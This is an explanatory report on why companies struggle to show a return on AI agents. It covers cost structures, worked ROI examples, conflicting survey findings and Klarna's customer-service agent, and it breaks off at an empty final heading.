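# Why companies struggle to show a return on AI agents, and what they have done about it

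## What an AI agent costs a company and how its return is worked out

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move paperwork between systems, and they expect this to cut costs or raise revenue. Many cannot show that it has, partly because the cost appears on a monthly invoice, while the benefit is often a few minutes saved here and there, which the accounts don't record.

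### Agents and assistants

An AI assistant answers or drafts on request and leaves the action to the user, while an agent also takes the action. For example, an employee back from a business trip can paste her receipts into an assistant and ask for a table of amounts by category. She then checks the table, enters the figures in the finance system, attaches the receipts and submits the claim. With an agent, she writes a single instruction to file the expenses for the trip. The agent searches her mailbox for receipts, extracts the amounts, compares them with the company's travel rules, fills in the form and submits it, perhaps pausing once for her approval. This saves her more time, but the agent needs access to her mail and permission to write to the finance system, and a hotel bill claimed twice may be in the company's books before anyone has looked at it.

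Definitions of an AI agent differ in detail. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as any system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly by itself, using tools to pursue set goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that can be applied to products. Among other things, a system must make at least three tool calls (requests to other programs) without step-by-step instructions and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

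Suppliers often sell both kinds of software under one name. In its late-2026 price list for Copilot products, Microsoft includes "everyday AI", such as chat and drafting help, in the monthly licence and charges by use for "work you hand off". However, the licence also includes some ready-made agents.

### What the company pays for

A seat is a licence for one named user, which the company usually pays for every month whether or not that person uses it. Microsoft charges large firms $30 a month for a Copilot seat. Under usage-based pricing, the company instead pays according to how much work the agent does, often by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one.

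Agents use far more tokens than assistants because, after each step, the software sends the model the whole history of the task again, with the latest result added. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends up 20,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 210,000 in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The models generally used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved, and the customer pays for failed attempts too.

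It is less clear how far a firm can plan for this. In the same experiments, two runs of one task differed in cost by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive of a task's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) drew its tasks from the same collection of problems, but found that costs varied by a factor of only 1.34 when identical instructions were repeated. It also found the distribution of costs easy to predict. A firm with thousands of similar tasks can therefore probably budget for the total, even if the cost of any one task remains uncertain.

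The model is only one item on the bill. The consulting firm EY lists seven categories in EY's *What is the true cost of an AI agent?* (2026) and points out that many of them sit in different departments' budgets or appear only after the agent is running. For an office agent, the main costs are these:

| Cost | What it covers | Where it tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Licences or tokens | Seats, or metered use of the model | Supplier's invoice |
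| Connection to company systems | Links to mail, finance and customer records | IT project budget |
| Data preparation | Removing outdated documents, correcting access rights | IT budget, or nowhere |
| Training | Courses, and the hours employees spend learning the tool | Partly in the training budget, mostly in ordinary wages |
| Human checking | Reviewing output and approving actions | Ordinary wages |
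| Security | Limits on access, monitoring, defence against attacks | Security budget |
| Errors | Corrections, refunds, lost customers | Spread across the firm |

Forrester (2025), a research firm, estimated several of these costs in a study of Copilot that Microsoft commissioned. It modelled a composite company of 25,000 employees that buys 3,000 seats in the first year and has 10,000 by the third. Over three years the company spends $17.1 million in present value, which discounts later spending by 10% a year. Licences cost $5.7 million, implementation and management cost $4.4 million, and training costs $6.9 million, including the time employees spend finding out what the tool can do. A manager who compares the benefit with the licence fee alone would leave out about two-thirds of the cost.

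### What the company gets back

An agent can lower spending, for instance when a firm cancels a contract with an outside call centre. It can raise output from the same staff, improve quality so that there is less work to redo, or bring in revenue through faster sales and customers who stay. The firm has to put a money value on each of these and avoid counting the same hour twice, once as a saving and again as extra output. The return on investment is then:

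return = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

The return applies to a stated period. A return of zero means the company only got its money back, and minus 100% means it lost everything it spent. Forrester's composite company gets $36.8 million in benefits for $17.1 million in costs, a return of 116%.

Deciding what counts as a benefit is the hard part of working out the return. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the British finance ministry's rules for reporting savings, separates gains that release cash from gains that do not. In its example, ten employees handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system lets the same ten handle 150. The gain has a money value, but spending would fall only if managers kept output at 100 queries and cut the budget. A private firm faces the same choice, but its extra output earns money only if somebody buys it.

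### An invented example

A hypothetical company buys 1,000 seats at $30 each per month, or $360,000 a year. It spends another $700,000 on integration, training and checking, which brings the total cost to $1.06 million.

Of the 1,000 people with a seat, 400 use the tool. Each of them saves 20 minutes a day over 220 working days, or about 73 hours a year. Together they save about 29,300 hours, worth about $1.47 million at $50 an hour. The return is ($1.47 million − $1.06 million) ÷ $1.06 million, or about 38%.

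If only a quarter of the saved time becomes useful output, the benefit falls to about $367,000 and the return to about minus 65%, even though the software, the users and the minutes saved are the same. The firm breaks even when about 72% of the saved time becomes useful output, but it cannot tell from its accounts whether the true share is 25% or 72%.

### Low use

The 600 people who never open the tool cost the firm $216,000 a year in seats. If only a quarter of the time saved is useful, cancelling those seats would raise the return only from minus 65% to minus 57%, because most of the money went on setting up and supporting the system. Getting those 600 people to use the tool would raise it more. If all 1,000 people saved their 20 minutes and costs stayed the same, the return would be about minus 14% with a quarter of the time counted and about 246% with all of it.

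A business case written before the purchase can easily overlook employees who have a licence but don't use the product. Forrester's model counts every employee with a licence as a user and credits each one outside sales, marketing and customer service with saving nine hours a month. A buyer who expects four in ten to use the product would have to scale down the benefits but leave most of the costs unchanged.

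### Saved time that never becomes money

The 29,300 hours in the example equal the yearly work of almost 17 full-time employees. But the firm cannot employ 17 fewer people, because the saving is 20 minutes a day from each of 400 employees. To turn the saved time into money, it would have to leave vacancies open, cut overtime, or give teams more work that customers pay for. A manager has to make each of these decisions after the tool has arrived.

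Without such decisions, the saved time may go to the employees. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 about AI tools in general. People who had used them for work in the previous week reported that the tools cut their working time by 3.8% on average, about 18 minutes of an eight-hour day, though roughly half reported little or no change. They also compared their output with a level of 100 before they used AI, and the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. Both measures are people's own estimates, and errors in them would weaken any correlation, so the true link may be stronger. Still, the finding is a reason not to price every saved minute at the full hourly wage. A calmer working day is a benefit,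 but it improves the employer's accounts only if, for example, fewer people resign.

Analysts commonly handle this problem by counting only part of the saved time as productive. Forrester counts 50%, a figure that it describes as standard in its method and did not measure at the companies it interviewed. In the invented example, 50% gives a return of about minus 31%. Whether the calculated return is positive or negative can therefore depend on a percentage that nobody at the company has measured.

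### Attribution

The benefit of an agent is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The latter, called the counterfactual, cannot be observed directly. Suppose the invented firm also replaced its old document search in the same spring, and the new search alone would have saved the 400 users eight minutes a day. The agent then accounts for 12 of the 20 minutes saved. Its benefit is $880,000, and the return falls from 38% to minus 17%, even if every minute saved is counted as money.

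Firms tend to bring in AI while they are also cleaning up data and reorganising teams, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of AI from those of the other changes. An energy and industrials executive interviewed for Deloitte's 2025 study *AI ROI* said that the company had managed only "a ballpark estimate of the benefits" for this reason. Comparing figures from before and after the purchase does not solve the problem. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates such comparisons as weak evidence, since other things could have caused the change.

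Comparing users with non-users is misleading. Suh and Oh found that motivated workers were more likely to take up AI, so the 400 users may have been quicker than their colleagues before the tool existed. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, removes that difference. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that software suits such trials well because an organisation can control who has access and when. The organisation can randomly choose who gets access, when each person gets it or, if everyone already has the tool, who receives training and encouragement to use it.

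If the invented firm had 2,000 office workers, it could assign the 1,000 seats at random and compare the output of everyone with a seat, including the 600 who ignore it, with the output of everyone without one. The likely effect is small. Twenty minutes is about 4% of a working day, and averaged over all 1,000 seat holders it comes to less than 2%. Ordinary variation in workload could hide a difference of that size for months, so finding nothing after six weeks would not show that the agent was useless. EY reports that 61% of the technology executives it surveyed believe AI creates more value than they can accurately quantify. They may be right, but weak measurement can also hide a loss.

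### Why a firm may invest despite early losses

A negative return in the first year does not by itself make the purchase a mistake, because much of the cost comes at the start and does not recur. Suppose $500,000 of the invented firm's $700,000 went on one-off integration and initial training. From the second year on, the system costs $560,000 a year. If 700 people now use it and half of the time they save is put to good use, the benefit in the second year is about $1.28 million. The return over the two years is then about 2%, and a third year like the second raises it to about 35%. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a more general version of this pattern, in which investment in new ways of working comes before the measured gains. Executives in Deloitte's survey mostly reported a satisfactory return after two to four years, whereas firms usually expect one from technology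 in seven to 12 months.

The argument depends on the second year being better than the first. If the second year is the same, with 400 users and a quarter of the time useful, the firm gets $367,000 for the $560,000 it spends and should stop. The $500,000 can't be recovered either way, so it is no reason to continue.

Small trials can also be worth their cost even when most of them fail. Ten pilots (limited trials before a firm relies on a system) at $100,000 each cost $1 million. If eight earn nothing and are closed, and the other two each earn $800,000 after their own running costs, the firm is $600,000 ahead. EY recommends this approach for the more ambitious uses of AI, with many small bets and further money only for those that succeed. The approach makes money only if managers actually close the pilots that fail.

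Executives also told Deloitte that they invest because competitors will. This can be sound reasoning, since a firm without agents may lose business if rivals use them to cut prices or answer customers faster. The firm should then compare its results with agents to the lower results it would expect without them, rather than to last year's accounts. But this reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending unless the firm estimates how many customers it would lose, and by when.

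## What company surveys say about returns

Companies rarely publish the return on their own AI projects, so most figures in the public debate come from surveys of managers. The results vary widely. Two reports published ten weeks apart in 2025 became known for opposite findings, one for a 95% failure rate and the other for a success rate of about 75%. Most of these surveys also ask about AI as a whole, so they don't measure the return on agents alone.

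### McKinsey's 2026 survey

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected in May and June 2026. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, which corrects for a surplus of replies from one country but not for the possibility that people interested in AI are more likely to reply. The respondents are also mostly senior. Of the roughly 1,500 who use AI in their own work, 72% are executives or senior managers.

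Among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller companies, the share stayed at about 22%. Scaling is the stage after experimenting and piloting. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, where still only about 12% said their company was doing so.

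Profits have not followed the same trend. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed at least some of their company's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit), compared with 39% in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). A two-point difference can easily arise by chance in samples of this size. About 6% of respondents, only 92 people, credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and also described its value as significant. That share was unchanged from the previous edition.

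These flat figures are weak evidence against agents. Large companies supplied 36% of the respondents, so a 13-point rise in the share of them scaling agents adds only about five points to the share among all respondents. If half of the companies that newly began scaling agents had also begun to see a profit from AI, the overall share reporting a profit from AI would have risen by less than three points, which a survey of this size could barely detect. The EBIT question also has a low threshold, so a company where AI's contribution grew from 1% of profit to 4% gives the same answer in both years.

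One in five respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their company's use of AI. About one in ten reported such a limit on chatbots, and about the same share did for agents and for coding agents. The 6% with the largest reported gains ran into cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as everyone else, so a limit may reflect heavy use rather than disappointment. Most companies do not seem to be cutting back on AI, since 60% of respondents expected theirs to invest more in it over the next year.

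### Why personal gains and flat profits can both be true

In the same survey, 80% of the people who use AI in their jobs said that it had improved their own productivity. McKinsey gave them a list of possible experiences and asked which applied. Someone who saves five minutes a week can tick "improves my productivity" as truthfully as someone who saves a day. The EBIT question is a much stricter test, because it concerns the whole company's profit after costs.

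Suppose 80% of a company's employees each save 4% of their working time, and a quarter of the saved time becomes useful output. Output then rises by 0.8%, before subtracting the cost of the software. Four in five employees would accurately report a personal gain that the finance director cannot find in the company's results.

Few companies seem to have turned saved hours into a smaller payroll. In the survey, only 14% of respondents at companies using AI said it had contributed to a fall in their total workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected a fall when McKinsey asked a year earlier. Two-thirds reported little or no change.

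Some survey respondents do report savings in individual departments. In supply chain management, 41% of respondents whose companies use AI there said it had lowered costs, the highest share for any function. But most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. A small saving in one department may be hard to see in the company's total costs, especially if spending on AI has gone up in another department.

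### The claim that 95% of projects fail

The most widely repeated figure on AI returns comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report issued in August 2025 by NANDA, an MIT initiative on AI agents. Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5% of AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on profit. Other outlets shortened this to the claim that 95% of generative AI projects fail or return nothing. That claim spread widely enough to contribute to a fall in technology shares.

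Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, examined the report in 2026 and found that the 95% is a share of all organisations in the sample, including the 80% that had never run a pilot. The figure covers only custom tools for specific tasks. Of the organisations sampled, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put a tool into production, meaning use in their real operations. The success rate among organisations that had run a pilot was therefore 25%.

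The 5% figure also leaves out the most common use of AI. Wiblin notes that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general tools such as ChatGPT for work. NANDA's researchers did not count this use because it improved individual productivity rather than the company's results. Wiblin objects that a well-managed firm should be able to profit from more productive staff. That is true in principle, but McKinsey's figures suggest that many firms have not done so.

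A custom tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the report does not define "marked" or "sustained". By this test, a project that broke even or became profitable in its ninth month was a failure. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, made a similar objection and added that the report barely explains how its researchers calculated the 95% figure.

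The sample was small. Estrada cited 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin the report describes 52 interviews and a survey of 153 people. The 5% seems to come from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's corrected rate of 25% is no more reliable, because it would rest on about ten companies that ran pilots. For three successes out of ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%.

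Another of the report's findings is hard to reconcile with either rate. According to BigDATAwire, projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time and projects built in-house about 33%, so the rate for any mix of the two would be at least about 33%. NANDA's researchers must have used a looser definition of success or a different set of projects for this comparison.

The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. Wiblin describes them as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow who work on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of a start-up that develops agents. They concluded that existing tools lack memory and do not adapt to their setting, recommended agent frameworks as the remedy, and named NANDA as one of the best ways forward. They did not disclose these interests in the report, and noted only that the views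 were not those of their employers.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that readers had to fill out a form to get the report. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* reproduces a LinkedIn discussion in which a commenter told Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who had questioned the figure, that NANDA had not replied to the commenter either.

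### Favourable answers at Wharton, unfavourable ones at PwC

The much more positive figure comes from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) surveyed 801 senior decision-makers at American companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 74% reported a positive return on generative AI so far, and 35% said it was significantly positive. In every industry, fewer than 7% reported a negative return.

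Respondents were asked to answer "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", so they could pass on the prevailing opinion in the office without having seen a calculation. The questionnaire gave "clear financial returns or major operational improvements" as examples of "significantly positive". A faster process that had not yet earned or saved any money would fit the second example.

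Korst and Puntoni also report that 72% of respondents said their company formally measured its return on generative AI, but the measures were often not financial. Among respondents whose companies did at least some measuring, 47% said the company measured employee engagement or productivity (the questionnaire's examples were clicks and hours of use). In the same group, 46% said the company tracked profits or losses from generative AI, which is about 43% of the whole sample. So at least three in ten respondents reported a positive return without saying that their company tracked these profits or losses.

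Wharton's result is much higher than McKinsey's, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. In Wharton's survey, 74% of respondents reported a positive return, while in McKinsey's previous survey, 39% reported an effect on EBIT. The samples also differ, since McKinsey's is worldwide and includes smaller companies. Timing cannot explain the gap, because Wharton's survey ran from 26 June to 11 July 2025 and McKinsey's ran from 25 June to 29 July.

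PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked about money more directly. For *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), it surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries between September and November 2025 about how AI had affected their company's revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. Of these executives, 30% said revenue had risen and 26% said costs had fallen. Both were reported by 12%, and neither by 56%. AI had raised costs, according to 22%.

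That means 44% saw at least one of the two benefits. But this group includes companies where both revenue and costs rose, about 9% of the total, and some of those may have lost money on AI. Without them, the share is about 35%, close to McKinsey's 37%. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that a little over a third of companies could point to a financial gain.

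Many of the companies with no gain had hardly used AI. Only 22% of chief executives said their company used it to a large extent to generate demand, the highest figure for any area. PwC found that companies with both benefits used AI more widely. For example, 44% of them applied it extensively to their products and services, compared with 17% of the rest. PwC adjusted for industry, size and location, but the comparison cannot show whether wide use produced the gains or early gains encouraged wider use.

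### The obstacles that companies name

Respondents to the Wharton survey most often named security risks, operational complexity and inaccurate data as barriers. A lack of training resources was also among the ten most common. Respondents who used generative AI less than once a week were ten percentage points more likely than regular users to mention resistance from employees and a lack of trust.

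Companies seem to be making their skills shortages worse. Korst and Puntoni found that nearly half of organisations reported gaps in technical skills, and 49% had trouble recruiting people with advanced technical skills. Yet the share investing in training had fallen by eight percentage points in a year. Some companies were trying to hire people who already had the skills instead, which is difficult if their competitors are looking for the same people.

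NANDA's respondents mostly blamed their organisations' unwillingness to adopt new tools, according to Wiblin. Accounts differ on what the report itself concluded. Fortune (2025), in a second article, described a "learning gap": people did not know how to use the tools or design work around them, though executives tended to blame the models. Wiblin emphasises the report's criticism that the tools did not learn. A buyer would address the first problem with training and the second with new software.

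These surveys record what managers believe went wrong. A manager whose project failed may find it easier to blame poor data than a poor choice of project. Answers also differ by seniority. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 47% of middle managers and non-managers reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Executives who decide where to spend money on AI may therefore underestimate the problems their staff run into.

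### Abandoned and cancelled projects

Fortune's second article also mentions a finding by the research firm S&P Global that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. As reported, the figure is a share of pilots, which would mean that more than half continued. A finding that 42% of companies had dropped most of their projects would be much worse, and the two claims are easy to confuse when one article repeats a figure from another.

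Even an accurate abandonment rate doesn't measure losses, because closing a failed pilot early limits its cost. A project that continues for years because nobody has checked whether it pays can lose far more, but it isn't counted as abandoned in these statistics.

Gartner, another research firm, forecast in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. That date is a year away, but so far McKinsey's figures show no general retreat from agents. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of large companies with no agents fell from 30% to 27%, the share only experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, and the share scaling agents rose. But these figures count companies, not projects. A company that cancels four agents and expands a fifth counts as scaling agents in McKinsey's survey, even though it has cancelled 80% of its projects. Gartner's forecast could therefore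 still be right even if the use of agents keeps growing.

### How wording, respondents and sponsors change the result

Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, set the headlines from NANDA and Wharton side by side as an example of how readers share whichever study suits them. A comparison of what each survey counted as success removes much of the contradiction:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share |
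|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA, 2025 | Apparently 52 interviewees | Custom tool in production with a marked, sustained effect within six months | 5% |
| Korst and Puntoni, 2025 | 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies | Positive return, judging by internal conversations | 74% |
| PwC, late 2025 | 4,454 chief executives | Higher revenue or lower costs from AI in the past 12 months | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Any positive contribution to EBIT | 37% |

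The figure chosen for the headline matters as much as the question the survey asked. A journalist could truthfully report from the Wharton data alone that 88% of technology and telecommunications companies have a positive return, that 54% of retailers do, or that only 27% of middle managers see a significantly positive return. PwC's report leads with the 56% that had neither benefit, but it could have led with the 44% that had at least one.

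Respondents' rank also affects their answers. In the Wharton survey, 81% of vice-presidents and more senior executives reported a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors. Managers were also twice as likely to say it was too early to tell. Senior executives may know more about the company's finances, or may be defending a purchase they approved. But PwC surveyed only chief executives and got much less favourable answers than Wharton did, probably because it asked specifically about revenue and costs.

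Most of the sponsors have something to sell. McKinsey and PwC both advise companies on AI, and both combine a disappointing average with a small group of successful companies whose habits they invite readers to copy, which suits a consultant looking for clients. PwC links to the NANDA report in a passage warning against small, isolated AI projects, despite the weaknesses that critics had already pointed out. Wharton sponsored its own survey, but the marketing consultancy GBK Collective, where Korst is a partner, carried it out. However, a sponsor's business does not reliably predict whether its main finding will be good or bad. People developing agents wrote the NANDA report, and they published the bleakest figure because they attributed the failures to the tools that agents were supposed to replace.

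## Klarna's customer service agent

Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later, is unusual in having put a dollar figure on what its AI agent saves. In early 2024 it announced that the agent did the work of 700 people. Its chief executive admitted in May 2025 that quality had suffered, but six months later he said the agent was doing the work of 853. Commentators cite the case both as proof that agents pay for themselves and as a warning against using them.

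### The launch

Klarna calls its customer service software an AI assistant, but it works as an agent, settling customers' requests without staff. It runs on OpenAI's models and deals with matters such as returns and payments. Klarna's announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, reported 2.3 million conversations in the first month, about two-thirds of all its customer service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with human staff. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Klarna expected the software to raise its profit by $40 million that year.

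Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, explained where the numbers came from in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers rather than employing the workers itself. It had usually needed about 3,000 of these workers and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. This saving is easier to turn into money than 20 minutes a day from each of 400 office workers, because the company can order less from its suppliers.

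The figure of 700 does not look inflated for the number of chats. If a full-time worker puts in 160 hours a month, 700 work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, they would have taken nearly four times as many hours. But each conversation may have required less than 11 minutes of work, because service workers often chat with several customers at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting.

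### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in October 2023, before it launched the agent. Its workforce then shrank as people left. Shibu (2025) reports in *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* that the company had 5,527 employees in 2022 and 2,907 in 2025.

The customer service agent took over work done by people employed by Klarna's suppliers, not by Klarna itself, though news reports often attribute this fall in headcount to the agent. A spokesperson also told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the drop during 2023. Klarna also uses AI in marketing and internal work, which may have helped it manage with fewer employees later.

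Part of the money saved by the freeze went to the employees who stayed. Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski won employees over by promising them a share of any productivity gains in their pay. Average pay rose from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000 in 2025. Multiplying headcount by average pay gives a rough wage bill of $696 million in 2022 and $590 million in 2025. The wage bill therefore fell by only about 15%, while headcount fell by 47%.

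### The return of human staff

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that Klarna had gone "too far" in automating customer service, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. AI had cut costs, but the service fell short of Klarna's standards. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that Klarna responded by recruiting remote workers, including students, people in rural areas and loyal Klarna users, and promising customers that they could always reach a person. Siemiatkowski called this an "Uber type" workforce, CX Dive (2025) reported. This arrangement presumably lets Klarna add staff when demand is high without guaranteeing anyone fixed shifts.

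Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and about an agent that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna reported in the first quarter of 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped since the launch. Both accounts can be accurate, because serious problems in a small group of customers barely change the average. If 5% of customers have a difficult case, and the share of them who are satisfied falls from 60% to 20%, average satisfaction falls by only two percentage points.

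Klarna also seems to have used some old evidence in its defence. In May 2025 a spokesperson said that the agent handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. These figures match the results from the agent's first month, when times fell from 11 minutes to two, or by 82%. They therefore probably do not show how good the service was 15 months later.

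### The claim of $60 million

On its earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) raised its estimate of the agent's work to 853 full-time jobs and put the saving at $60 million, or about $70,000 per job. Its 2024 forecast was $40 million for 700 jobs, or about $57,000 per job. If both figures cover a year and Klarna calculated them in the same way, the extra 153 jobs account for $20 million of the saving, or about $131,000 each. That would be unusually high for outsourced customer service, so Klarna probably calculated the two figures differently.

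Siemiatkowski did not say on the call what period the $60 million covers. If it covers the whole time since the launch, about 21 months earlier, Klarna saved only about $34 million a year, or roughly $40,000 per job.

He did not give the cost of the system either. In 2024 he had counted only the reduction in payments to suppliers, but Klarna also has to pay for the model, the engineers who maintain the agent and the people who check its answers. If the saving is $60 million a year, the return is 200% if these cost $20 million a year and 20% if they cost $50 million. Some software suppliers charge a fixed price per conversation or resolved request, which makes the cost of an agent easier to see. At the volume of its first month, Klarna's agent would handle about 28 million conversations a year, so an annual saving of $60 million would disappear if each conversation cost about $2.20. If the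 $60 million covers the whole period since the launch, the break-even cost is about $1.25 per conversation.

The saving also depends on what Klarna would have spent without the agent. In 2024 Siemiatkowski used the budget for suppliers as the comparison. A budget is a forecast, and a generous one makes the saving look larger. Klarna could have tested the saving by keeping the old service in a few comparable countries for some months and tracking the cost of each request there.

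Worse service would also reduce the return. Leggett warned that customers who have poor experiences eventually leave. In late 2025, Klarna earned about $28 in revenue a year from its average consumer, of which about 31%, or $9, remained after the costs of payments, funding and bad loans. It would have to lose almost seven million consumers for a year, about 6% of the total, to cancel out a saving of $60 million. That seems unlikely, since the number of active consumers rose from 114 million to 122 million over the following year. But Klarna was also adding shops and launching products, and growth from those could have hidden a smaller loss caused by the agent.

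### What the accounts show

Klarna's quarterly results include a line for customer service and operations. In the third quarter of 2025 the company spent $53 million on it, up from $44 million a year earlier, Klarna (2025) reported. CX Dive gives $50 million and $42 million for the same quarters, a similar rate of increase. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million, compared with $51 million a year before. The revenue figures for 2024 and for the second quarter of 2025 in this table are worked out from the growth rates that Klarna published:

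| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $44 million | about $705 million | 6.2% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $51 million | about $820 million | 6.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $903 million | 5.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $1,042 million | 5.6% |

Klarna was growing quickly and might have spent even more without the agent, so rising costs do not disprove the saving. Costs could also have fallen as a share of revenue without any saving, because revenue per active consumer rose by 24% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as people used Klarna for more of their spending.

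Cost per transaction is a better measure. Klarna reported 3.4 million transactions a day with its results for the third quarter of 2025. That is about 313 million for the quarter, at a service cost of about 17 cents each. In the second quarter of 2026, with 3.8 million transactions a day, the cost was again about 17 cents. These estimates are rough because the expense line includes operations other than customer service and exchange rates affect the dollar amounts.

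Still, the agent's growing share of the work did not visibly make service cheaper over those nine months. The cost of the new human staff may have offset some of the saving, or the large saving may have come right at the start. If the agent saves $60 million a year, service would have cost about 22 cents per transaction without it, almost five cents more. All four quarters in the table fall after the launch, so a figure for 2023 would help to test this, although Klarna has changed in other ways since then.

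The cost of the agent itself may appear elsewhere in the accounts. Klarna's spending on technology and product development rose from $107 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $123 million in the third quarter of 2025. If any of that increase went on the agent, comparing customer service costs alone would overstate the return.

Klarna credits AI with a broader change in its finances. Klarna (2026) reported that revenue rose by 104% and operating expenses fell by 8% between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025. But that period begins more than a year before the agent's launch and includes the fall in headcount that the company did not directly attribute to AI. In 2025 alone, operating expenses before credit losses rose by 4% at the Swedish subsidiary that owns Klarna's bank. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes this mainly to share-based pay and exchange rates.

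An earlier sign of AI savings did not last. Klarna's sales and marketing costs fell by 16% in the first nine months of 2024, and Wayt (2024), in *Klarna's AI Savings*, saw some evidence in the accounts for that period that AI was helping. In the second quarter of 2026, those costs were 38% higher than a year before. Whatever AI contributed, Klarna may have held back on marketing before its stock market listing in September 2025 and spent more afterwards.

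Klarna's total profit is too coarse a measure to show whether the agent produced a return. The company went from a net profit of $9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a net loss of $65 million in the third, according to Klarna (2026). A saving of $60 million a year is $15 million a quarter, which is small compared with that $74 million swing and with the third quarter's provisions for bad loans of about $200 million.

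### How requests reach the agent or a person

A company can divide customer requests between software and people in two main ways. It can sort them on arrival, sending a question about a delivery date to the agent and a suspected fraud to a person, or it can let the agent try first and hand over whatever it cannot finish. The agent may hand over a request because the customer asks for a person, because it finds no answer in the company's documents, or because the company reserves certain decisions for staff. If the agent hands over too readily, the company pays for both the software and the worker, but if it hands over too late, the customer gets several useless answers and then has to explain the problem again.

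Klarna's early users often experienced the chatbot as a gateway to human support, according to FinTech Weekly. A company could count a chat as "handled" by the agent even if a person had to finish it, so the published figures may include such chats.

Either way, the agent ends up with the easier requests, and Klarna's own numbers are evidence of this. The agent took two-thirds of the chats but replaced only 700 of about 3,000 workers, or 23%. If those workers only answered chats, each remaining chat took six to seven times as much work as one the agent handled. The true ratio is lower if they also answered phone calls and emails.

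This makes average scores misleading. Suppose 80% of a company's requests are easy, and human staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy requests and 60% of those with hard ones, for an average of 84%. The company then hands all the easy requests to an agent that satisfies 80% of those customers. The agent now scores 80% and the human staff 60%, so the agent looks better, even though the staff scored 90% on the same easy requests. Average satisfaction across all customers has fallen to 76%.

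Klarna's claim that customers rate its agent as highly as human staff is therefore weak evidence of equal quality. If staff get the harder requests, an equal score could mean that the agent does worse on comparable ones. The fall from 11 minutes to two is similarly hard to interpret if the 11 minutes are an average that includes difficult cases. Klarna could make a fair comparison by sending a random share of the easy requests to staff and comparing the results. Researchers have also used randomised trials to test AI help for service workers.

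### Reversal or adjustment

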